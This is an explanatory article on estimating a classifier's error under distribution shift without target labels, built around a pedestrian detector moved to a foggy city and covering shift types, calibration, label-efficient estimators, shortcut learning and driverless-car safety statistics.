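# Estimating a model's error in new conditions without labelled data, and its use in safety-critical deployment

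## Test error, distribution shift and the data available

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers fit it to examples whose correct classes they know, then use it on cases whose classes they do not know. Its test error is the share of these new cases it gets wrong, and its accuracy is one minus that share. Measuring test error requires the correct classes for a sample of the new cases, which come from a person or a later outcome. Unsupervised accuracy estimation is the attempt to predict test error without those correct classes.

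The example used throughout is a camera model in a car that takes a patch of an image and outputs "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". (Real detectors also draw a box around each person, which complicates the scoring but not the definitions.) The developers collected their pictures in one city, in clear weather, and paid people to mark the patches that contained a person. They now want to run the car in a second city, where fog is common. They have plenty of footage from the second city, but nobody has marked the pedestrians in it.

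The correct answer for a patch is its label. The training data come from the source distribution, here the clear-weather city, and in use the model meets the target distribution, here the foggy city. A patch from the source distribution is in-distribution (ID), and a patch from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). Developers normally estimate error on a validation set of labelled source data held back from training. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) state in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that this estimate is sound only if the incoming cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the training data. The foggy city does not meet this condition because its patches come from a different distribution.

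### The formal setting

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give the standard statement of the problem. Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label, and $f$ for a model that is already trained and stays fixed. The developer has:

- the model $f$;
- $n$ labelled pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ from the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$, none of them part of the training set;
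- $m$ inputs from the target distribution $p_T(x)$, without labels.

The quantity sought is the target error,

$$\varepsilon_T(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\big(f(x) \neq y\big).$$

The validation set gives the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\{f(x_i)\neq y_i\}$, where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. As $n$ grows, this average approaches the source error $\varepsilon_S(f)$. A larger validation set from the clear city therefore gives a more precise estimate of $\varepsilon_S$ but does not change the gap between $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$.

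Splitting the target error into two factors makes the difficulty easier to see:

$$\varepsilon_T(f) = \int p_T(x)\,\Pr_T\big(y \neq f(x) \mid x\big)\,dx.$$

The foggy footage is direct evidence about $p_T(x)$, which describes which images occur and how often. The error also depends on how likely the model is to be wrong on a given image, and this depends on $p_T(y\mid x)$, the relation between image and label in the foggy city. Images alone do not determine that relation, and Garg and colleagues prove that no method can recover the error in general without some assumption about the shift.

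Papers differ in whether they define accuracy on a particular batch or on the distribution behind it. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines it on the batch. The choice matters little for large batches. If the true error is 5%, the error in a random batch of 10,000 patches will typically differ from it by about 0.2 percentage points. Papers using either definition score an estimate by its estimation error, the absolute gap between estimated and true accuracy.

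The target distribution can also change over time, as when fog thickens or lifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for this with a running risk, the average of the expected losses over all the cases seen so far, each of which may come from a different distribution. Their framework accepts any bounded loss, so in driving a missed pedestrian can count for more than a false alarm, whereas plain test error counts them equally.

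Estimating the error of a fixed $f$ is also a different problem from choosing a model. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) distinguishes dataset-centric evaluation, which estimates one model's accuracy on several unlabelled test sets, from model-centric evaluation, which compares several models on a single unlabelled test set to find the best. A ranking of three detectors is enough to pick the best one for the foggy city, but deciding whether that detector is good enough to drive with requires an estimate of its error.

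### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so that $p_S(x,y) \neq p_T(x,y)$. The joint distribution can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$ or as $p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. The usual kinds of shift differ in which factor stays constant.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, 2% of the source images and 40% of the target images might show dusk, while a given dusk image is as likely to contain a pedestrian in either city. Garg and colleagues add a support condition, which requires that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. The running example does not meet this condition. If the training city had no fog, the source data contain no relation between foggy images and labels that could stay the same. Work on image classifiers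 often uses the term more loosely. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) call a shift a covariate shift whenever the changed image still belongs to one of the training classes. Fog is a covariate shift under this looser definition, but meeting that definition does not justify using mathematics that depends on the strict one.

Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change while the appearance of each class, $p(x\mid y)$, does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard example. A model learns to find pneumonia in chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients have it, and one January it reports pneumonia in 5% of them. The model has not changed, so its inputs must have, and the clinic needs to know whether the model is still accurate. Label shift also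 occurs when a car moves from a ring road, where 5% of patches contain a pedestrian, to a market district, where 30% do and the pedestrians look the same. Suppose the model misses 10% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 2% of empty patches. Its error is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4% on the ring road and 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2% = 4.4% in the market district, although its error rate on each class has not changed.

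Label shift also changes the probability that an ambiguous image shows a pedestrian. Suppose a blurred upright shape is four times as common among pedestrian patches as among empty ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is a pedestrian is 17% on the ring road and 63% in the market district, so the best label for the same pixels changes from empty to pedestrian. Covariate shift assumes that this probability stays the same, so a developer has to decide which of the two assumptions applies. Both can hold in special cases, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a label that the input determines completely. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) excludes this overlap by defining covariate shift so that $p(x\mid y)$ must change.

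The remaining kind of shift is a change in the relation between input and label, usually called concept shift. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which the same application form no longer indicates the same class. *Shift Happens* (2021) reserves the term for cases where $p(x)$ or $p(y)$ stays fixed while both conditional distributions change; other writers apply it to any change in $p(y\mid x)$. In driving, an operator in one city might label a person on an electric scooter as a vehicle, while an operator in another city labels them as a pedestrian. If scooters are equally common in both cities, the images have the same distribution, and comparing footage will not reveal the change. Fog can also change the relation without a new labelling rule, because it makes many different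 scenes look alike. A faint vertical smear that is nearly always a bollard in clear weather may quite often be a person in fog.

A real move between cities tends to combine these shifts. Fewer people may walk in fog, those who do look different, and the same pixels imply a different probability that a pedestrian is present. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe the same problem in medicine, where an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms, so neither the covariate shift assumption nor the label shift assumption holds. Most methods for estimating performance assume that $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. That paper addresses settings where the population changes and data quality degrades at the same time, as would happen if a car entered the foggy city with a smeared lens.

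### Confidence and calibration

A neural network classifier computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for each class $k$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. It predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is called its confidence.

Whether a confidence of 0.8 deserves to be read as an 80% chance of being right is a matter of calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

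$$\Pr\big(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p\big) = p,$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of departure from this ideal is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size.

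Calibration is defined for a particular distribution, so a model can be calibrated in the clear city and badly overconfident in the foggy one. Checking its calibration in the foggy city would require labels that are not available.

If a model is calibrated on the target data, its average confidence there equals its accuracy, but the two can also be equal when the model is miscalibrated. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 on half the patches and is right on 70% of them, and has a confidence of 0.9 on the other half and is right on 80%. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, yet its ECE is 10 percentage points. Calibration also does not ensure that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every patch a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not indicate which patches it got wrong.

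### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Papers on reliability use the vocabulary of shift, confidence and OOD data for several different jobs.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What settles whether it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error estimation | a batch of target inputs | one number, the share of wrong answers | the labels of the batch |
| Shift detection | a source batch and a target batch | whether their distributions differ | the origin of the two batches |
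| OOD detection | a single input | familiar or unfamiliar | the origin of that input |
| Failure prediction | a single input and the model's answer | probably right or probably wrong | the label of that input |

Shift detection is a statistical test. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) use the null hypothesis that source and target inputs have the same distribution, and they note that their framework cannot determine whether any given sample is in- or out-of-distribution. For example, a test on a week of footage from a new city can give strong evidence that the footage differs from the source data, but it does not identify which frames are unusual.

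OOD detection judges single inputs, but much of the literature defines it narrowly. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as rejecting inputs from classes that were absent in training, such as a horse shown to a model trained only on cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A pedestrian in fog is not OOD by that definition, because "pedestrian" is a known class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors measure only whether an input produces atypical internal features or an unconfident prediction, not whether it came from another distribution.

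Jaeger and colleagues use two labels to distinguish OOD detection from failure prediction. The outlier label marks whether an input is foreign to the training data, and the failure label marks whether the model got it wrong. When conditions change gradually, the outlier label is partly subjective, because there is no clear visibility at which a misty street stops being in-distribution. The failure label is definite once the correct answer is known. A model can also classify an outlier correctly, such as a pedestrian in fog, or fail on an in-distribution input, such as a pedestrian in sunshine.

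Both checks may be useful in a deployed system. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) accepts an answer only if the input passes a threshold for familiarity and the prediction passes another for confidence. Its scoring counts every accepted OOD input as a failure. That is reasonable for unseen classes, which the model cannot classify correctly, but it would be too harsh for fog, where the model's prediction may well be correct.

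Of these tasks, failure prediction and error estimation are the most closely related. Counting the entries in a perfect list of wrong answers gives the error rate, but the rate can't be used to recover the list. An error rate of 8% on 1,000 patches means 80 mistakes, without showing which patches they are. An error estimate can also be exactly right when the list behind it is wrong, as when a method flags 80 correct patches and misses all 80 real mistakes. Chen and colleagues therefore score the two tasks separately. They score error estimation by the gap between estimated and true accuracy, and failure prediction by the number of patches that are either flagged or wrong but not both, which would be 160 in this example.

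### A large change in inputs and a small one

Detecting a shift is also a poor substitute for estimating the error. Suppose the source images are half sunny and half overcast, and the pedestrian model errs on 2% of each. If every image in a deployment is overcast, half of the probability has moved and any reasonable test will detect the shift, but the error is still 2%. In another deployment, 97% of the images keep the old mix and 3% show dense fog, in which the model errs 60% of the time. Only 3% of the probability has moved, but the error is 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 60% ≈ 3.7%, nearly double the source error.

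The error depends only on how much probability falls on the model's mistakes. Let $M$ be the set of all pairs $(x,y)$ for which $f(x) \neq y$. Then $\varepsilon_T(f)$ is the probability of $M$ under the target distribution, and a shift that only moves probability among pairs outside $M$ doesn't change the error, however large the shift is. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses this argument to explain results on four real tabular datasets, including records of diabetes readmissions and credit defaults. Five standard shift detectors distinguished the source data from the shifted data with scores of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but accuracy fell by less than the paper's threshold for harm, about 4.8 percentage points. A hospital or a car maker might not regard a loss just below that threshold as harmless.

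A shift is benign if it leaves performance more or less intact and harmful, or "malignant" in the wording of Rabanser and colleagues, if it damages performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas define a shift as harmful if the target risk exceeds the source risk by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, which the user chooses in advance. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) likewise focuses on changes in the distribution of the model's errors, whatever mixture of covariate and label shift causes them. With labels from the foggy city, we could check a tolerance of one percentage point by counting the model's errors.

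## Why labelled data from new conditions are missing

The developers of the pedestrian model could pay people to label the foggy footage, as they did for footage from the city with clear weather. How practical this is depends mostly on how much work each label takes and how often the new conditions occur. Some labels also arrive too late to be useful, and nobody can label data from conditions that have not yet occurred.

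### Cost and delay

In the running example, a label is a yes or a no for one patch, but automated cars need more detailed labels. A 3D box records an object's position, size and heading, which an annotator works out from camera images and laser measurements. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so the annotator must trace the outline of everything in the picture. Fog makes labelling harder, because a person who barely shows up in the camera image is also hard for the annotator to see. In medicine, labelling a scan can take a specialist's time. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) mentions slow and expensive scientific measurements as another common obstacle.

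Even records of real outcomes may need labelling by hand. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the US car insurers' research institute, wanted to compare driverless cars with human drivers on crashes serious enough to report to the police. Its researchers had to judge the driverless crashes case by case, as *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene. By this standard, they estimated that 22% of 736 public-road crashes were reportable.

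Other labels do not exist yet when the model makes its prediction. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses hospital records in which one outcome is a return to the emergency department within 30 days. If a hospital's patients change in January, it can't finish counting the January errors of a model that predicts these returns until the beginning of March. Crash data take longer to arrive. Waymo (2025), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, published its data up to June 2025 on 16 September, eleven weeks after the period ended. The IIHS study appeared in July 2026 and covers driving from 2021 to 2024.

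### Rarity

Suppose dense fog appears in 1 frame in 10,000. A random sample would then need 10 million frames to contain about 1,000 foggy ones. At ten frames a second, that is 278 hours of driving, which a small fleet can record in a few days, but labelling every frame would take 1.7 million hours at an assumed ten minutes each. Developers can search for fog first and label only the frames they find. This takes much less labelling, but the sample then represents only the fog that the search can recognise. For something like a person lying in the road, the search may depend on a model with the same weaknesses as the one under test.

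Low error rates require large samples too. If a model misses a share $p$ of pedestrians, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a model misses none of $n$ cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about $3/n$, where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3$. No misses in 300 cases therefore gives a bound of about 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases. If a suitable case turns up in 1 frame in 10,000, developers need a random sample of about 300 million frames to find that many. A single miss raises the constant from 3 to about 4.7, so they would need about 47,000 cases for the same bound.

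The calculation requires independent cases, but consecutive video frames are not independent. At ten frames a second, a camera takes 50 pictures of a pedestrian who is in view for five seconds. The person, the background and the fog hardly change between frames, so a model that detects the person in one frame will probably detect them in the next. Three hundred frames without a miss may show only six pedestrians. If the model detects each pedestrian either in every frame or in none, those frames count as only six observations, and the 95% bound on the miss rate is 39% instead of 1%.

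Labelling takes less effort if one human answer covers several image patches. In *Interactively Test Driving an Object Detector*, Anirudh and Turaga (2014) borrowed this idea from the pooled testing of blood samples to estimate how many pedestrians a detector had missed. They averaged several patches into one image and asked a person whether it contained a pedestrian. If each pool holds $s$ patches and the person marks $n$ of $T$ pools as positive, the estimated share of patches with a missed pedestrian is $1-(1-n/T)^{1/s}$. With two patches per pool, 10 positives in 200 pools give 2.5%. Pairing at most halves the number of answers needed, which helps little when only 1 patch in 10,000 contains a missed pedestrian, and averaging may make a faint figure in fog impossible to see.

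### Miles needed to demonstrate safety

For crashes, the same arithmetic gives very large distances. In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for injuries |
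|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below the human one, if the cars really are 20% better (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the zero-failure formula, with miles in place of frames: $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-1.09\times 10^{-8})$. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A test of 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in the death rate, and detecting a 5% reduction with 80% probability would take 215 billion miles.

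Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. By 2026, Waymo operated more than 4,000 cars and drove 50 million miles in three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take 55 years.

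Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the smallest RAND figure for deaths, which applies only to a record with no deaths. The news site tucson.com, in *Data* (2026), describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them. The human benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault, and a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

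Estimating the rate of a more frequent outcome takes less driving. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers across five areas, a statistically significant difference. This is the company's own analysis, and its human benchmark comes from police reports. The evidence from a single new city is weaker. Waymo recorded no such crash in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance at its benchmark rate. If its cars crashed at the human rate, there would be a 15% chance of recording none. Waymo also states that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so all these miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

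### Conditions that change or that nobody foresaw

Conditions can change while a developer is still collecting labels. Between two updates of its safety figures, Waymo merged its service areas around San Francisco and began serving more complex environments, including airports. The company wrote that its operating environment had "changed substantially" while its safety record held up. It could confirm that the record had held up only after its cars had driven in the new conditions.

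The model also changes between software releases. Waymo assesses each release before deployment, so its accumulated miles come from many versions. Developers can run a new version on old labelled images, but an old crash record is less informative about the new version, which might have braked earlier or taken another route.

Developers can collect test data only for conditions they think of. *Data* reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix its operations around construction sites. This is a mild case, because construction sites are a familiar hazard, but the pause came after the service had opened to passengers. Before electric scooters reached the streets, developers had no street scenes with scooters to label.

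### Substitutes for real labels

In a simulator, the program that places a pedestrian in a scene also supplies the label, so producing 30,000 labelled foggy crossings takes little more than computing time. But the model's error rate on these rendered images equals its error rate in the foggy city only if the simulator reproduces the features the model relies on and the frequency of each situation, and checking this takes real labelled images. The simulator also omits situations its designers did not think of. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as a supplement to road testing, but doubt that even the two together could establish safety before release.

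Another option is to corrupt labelled source images artificially. The standard model of fog blends the clear colour $J$ of each pixel with the colour $A$ of the fog, according to the distance $d$ of the object:

$$I = tJ + (1-t)A, \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

With a visibility of 100 metres, the attenuation coefficient $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre, and a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 22% of their contrast. The original label still applies to the image with simulated fog, so developers can measure the error at any simulated fog density. However, the images still show the original clear-weather streets, with as many pedestrians as on a clear day and without wet lenses or headlight glare. Estimators that use artificially shifted datasets to learn how accuracy falls have the same gap in their training data.

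Public benchmarks of shifted data, such as the WILDS collection, contain real inputs with real labels. They are useful for comparing methods, but a benchmark's images of a foggy city were taken with a different camera and on different streets from the deployed system's, and perhaps labelled under a different rule for people on scooters. The benchmark also stays fixed while conditions on the road change, and its scores overstate performance once developers have tuned their models on it.

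### What a few target labels buy

A modest number of labels from the foggy city avoids all of these mismatches. If the developers label $n$ randomly chosen patches and the true error is $\varepsilon$, the 95% interval around the observed error is about $\pm 1.96\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)/n}$. For a true error of 10%, 1,000 labels give ±1.9 percentage points and 100 labels give ±5.9. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels, and reaching ±1 point takes about 3,500.

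Prediction-powered inference uses unlabelled cases to narrow this interval. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for means and other statistical quantities, and a model's error is the mean of the 0-or-1 indicator of a wrong answer, here written $e$. The developers need a function $g(x)$ that predicts $e$ without the label, such as one minus the model's confidence. They average $g$ over $N$ unlabelled patches $\tilde{x}_j$ and use the $n$ labelled patches to correct the result:

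$$\hat{\varepsilon}_T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde{x}_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(x_i)-e_i\big).$$

Suppose the average predicted error is 6.0% on 100,000 unlabelled patches. On 1,000 labelled patches it is 6.2%, while the observed error is 10.1%. The predictions are 3.9 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 9.9%. Its 95% interval is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{g-e}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_g}{N}},$$

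where the two $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of $g-e$ and of $g$. Because $N$ is large, the first term dominates. If $g$ removes half the variance of $e$, the interval shrinks from ±1.9 to ±1.3 points, which would otherwise take twice as many labels.

The interval remains valid when $g$ is badly calibrated, because the labelled patches reveal the bias. But a poor $g$ can make the interval wider than one based on the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adapting to the quality of the predictions. If no good predictor is available, Zrnic offers a variant that trains one on the labelled data and corrects for its bias.

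In its basic form, the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, although Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some forms of distribution shift. Labels from the clear city would therefore not be suitable for correcting the foggy city's estimate. If predicted and observed error agreed in the clear city, the correction would be zero and the estimate for the foggy city would stay at 6%.

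Semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), the method of Shanmugam and colleagues, also combines a few labels with many unlabelled cases, but draws on several classifiers at once. A car maker might use successive versions of its pedestrian model. Each patch then has a list of scores, one from each version, and SSME treats the lists as a mixture of two distributions, one for pedestrian patches and one for empty ones. It fits them by repeating two steps:

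1. For each unlabelled patch, compute the probability that it contains a pedestrian, given the current distributions.
2. Re-estimate the distributions and the class frequencies, weighting each patch by these probabilities. Labelled patches keep their known class.

After the fit, SSME draws labels for the unlabelled patches from the final probabilities, scores each classifier against both the drawn and real labels, and averages the scores over many draws.

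Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME on five two-class tasks involving hospital records, online comments and molecules. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, it estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average, against 3.4 for the closest competing method. Compared with using the labels alone, SSME reduced the estimation error by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100. Much of the advantage comes from the imprecision of an estimate based on only 20 labels, which has an interval of roughly ±13 points when the true error is 10%. Fitting the mixture to one classifier at a time gave worse estimates. According to the abstract, SSME's error was 2.4 times smaller than that of the next best method, but in the results section 2.4 is the factor by which that other method improved on labels alone.

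SSME can fail when all the classifiers make the same confident mistake. If every version takes a certain faint shape for a bollard, the fit will probably assign those patches to the empty class. If those patches make up 3% of the footage, 20 random labels have a 54% chance of including none of them. SSME's theoretical error bounds don't rule out this failure, because they assume a simplified case in which the scores follow two bell-shaped distributions. SSME also needs its labels to come from the same distribution as the unlabelled cases, and Shanmugam and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work.

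## Why a good validation score can mislead

Developers who have no labels from the foggy city can still measure the model's accuracy on their validation set from the clear city. That accuracy applies only to the clear city, however many images they label there.

### A shortcut that stops working

A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a property of the input that tends to accompany a label in the source data without any lasting connection to it. Suppose that people in the clear city keep to the pavements. Patches with pavement in the background then usually contain a pedestrian, patches with bare road usually do not, and a guess from the background alone would be right 95% of the time. The pedestrian model has learned to use the background as well as the shape of the person. It is right on 98% of patches where the background agrees with the label and on 40% of patches where it does not, so its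 source accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 40\% = 95.1\%.$$

With 10,000 labels, the 95% interval around this figure is about ±0.4 percentage points. In the foggy city many streets have no pavement, people walk in the road, and the background agrees with the label in only 50% of patches. Accuracy there is

$$0.50 \times 98\% + 0.50 \times 40\% = 69\%.$$

The error has risen from 4.9% to 31%, although the model is as accurate as before within each group of patches. A million source labels would have narrowed the confidence interval to ±0.04 points, but it would still have been centred on an accuracy of 95.1%.

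In about 500 of the validation set's 10,000 patches, the background conflicts with the label, and the model gets about 300 of those wrong. Developers would notice this if they thought to sort the patches by background. But to predict accuracy in fog, they would also need to know how often background and label conflict there, which they can't measure without labels.

Theory limits how far accuracy can fall, but only loosely. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) cites the standard bound, under which source and target accuracy differ by at most the distance between the two distributions. One such distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of cases. Here it is 0.45, because the share of patches with an agreeing background drops from 95% to 50%. The bound therefore allows any target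 accuracy from 50.1% to 100%.

### How training produces shortcuts

The usual illustration is a model that tells cows from camels. Most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the model learns to use the background, and its accuracy drops sharply on cows in deserts and camels in meadows. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why this happens even when the animal's shape is enough to identify it. In their simplest model the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the input has two features:

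- $x_{\text{inv}} = y$, a predictive feature such as shape, which always matches the label;
- $x_{\text{sp}}$, a spurious feature such as background, which equals $By$ with probability $p$ and $-By$ with probability $1-p$. Here $p$ is at least 0.5 and below 1, and $B$ sets the strength of the background signal.

Only the behaviour of $x_{\text{sp}}$ may change in the target, so a classifier that used shape alone would make no errors anywhere. On these data, a method that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples would find that classifier. Real networks still use backgrounds, and Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to two kinds of skew, one geometric and one statistical, that the spurious correlation creates in the training data. They also prove that, in tasks this easy, linear classifiers ignore the spurious feature when neither skew is present.

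A short calculation illustrates the statistical skew. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its training loss. If both weights start at zero, the first step moves each one in proportion to the average of $y$ times its feature, which is 1 for shape and $B(2p-1)$ for background. With $p = 0.95$ and $B = 2$, the background weight is 1.8 times the shape weight. The background then contributes 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 times as much to the score as the shape, so the model's prediction matches the background whenever the two conflict. The model is right on 95% of source cases, but on only 50% of target cases if $p$ falls to 0.5 there. Further training corrects this slowly, because only the 5% of examples with a conflicting background push the background weight down.

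Nagarajan and colleagues observed the same failure on handwritten digits. They put the first five digits in one class and the other five in another, and added a two-valued feature to stand in for background colour. They varied how often the feature matched the label in training, from half of the cases to all of them. In the test it never matched. Test accuracy was lower the more often the feature had matched the label in training.

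*SpurAudio* (2026) tests few-shot audio classifiers, which learn each class from one or five labelled clips. Accuracy fell when the background sounds no longer matched the class, and fell further when clips' backgrounds more often matched those in the examples of a different class.

### New groups, worse sensors and lost calibration

Kinds of people who were rare in the clear city may also be more common in the foggy one. Suppose 0.2% of source patches show someone under an umbrella and the model gets half of these wrong. Those errors add 0.1 percentage points to the source error, too little to notice. If umbrellas appear in 10% of target patches and the model still gets half of them wrong, they add 5 points to the target error.

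A change in a feature can disrupt a model's predictions even if that feature carried no information about the label in training. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives the example of a training set in which everyone has black hair. Hair colour can't help to separate the classes there, but the model's predicted probabilities dropped on a test set in which everyone had grey hair.

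Sensors get worse with use, but validation images usually come from cameras in good condition. Miller and colleagues tested a simple form of degradation by adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Accuracy on the clean images explained only 44% of the variation between models in accuracy on the noisy ones, so a high score on clean images was weak evidence that a model could cope with noise.

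Good calibration in the clear city does not carry over to fog either. If the pedestrian model gave every patch a confidence of 95.1%, it would be overconfident by 26 points in the foggy city. Recalibrating it on more source labels would not reduce this gap, because its confidence already matches its source accuracy. Estimators that rely on calibration would be off by the same 26 points.

### Choosing between models

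Validation scores can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the developers also have a shape model, which ignores the background and is right on 93% of patches in both cities. The model with the shortcut, which we call the background model, scores 2.1 points higher than the shape model on the validation set but 24 points lower in the foggy city. A larger validation set would make the developers more certain of the wrong choice. If the background agrees with the label in a share $q$ of patches, the background model's accuracy is $0.40 + 0.58q$, which exceeds the shape model's 93% only when $q$ is above 91.4%.

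Researchers who design training methods for new conditions have the same difficulty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that such a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for selecting a model. They compared nine methods on seven groups of datasets under three selection rules. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss on the pooled source data, matched the best published results when they implemented it carefully.

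*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports cases in several real datasets where models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. In these cases, researchers who keep only the models with the best source scores will discard the models that do best on the target data.

### Accuracy on the line

Experiments suggest that such reversals are uncommon. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. For many shifts, the points lay close to a rising straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of source data moved it along the line but not away from it. Where this pattern holds, validation scores overstate target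 accuracy, but the model with the highest score is still the right one to choose.

The points form a straight line only after a change of scale. The probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the top of the scale, where a gain of one point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. The relation is then

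$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S) + b.$$

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted this line to CIFAR-10 pictures with simulated fog and obtained $a = 0.834$ and $b = -0.228$. A model with 95% accuracy on the clear pictures has a probit value of 1.645. The line gives 0.834 × 1.645 − 0.228 = 1.144, or 87% accuracy in fog. By the same calculation, 90% on clear pictures becomes 80% in fog, and 98% becomes 93%.

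How well the line fits depends heavily on the shift. The table gives the $R^2$ values from Baek and colleagues. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in target accuracy, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for.

| Task | What changes in the target | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (FMoW) | years and regions | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | simulated fog | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | simulated snow | 0.974 |
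| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | camera locations | 0.738 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | hospital | 0.263 |

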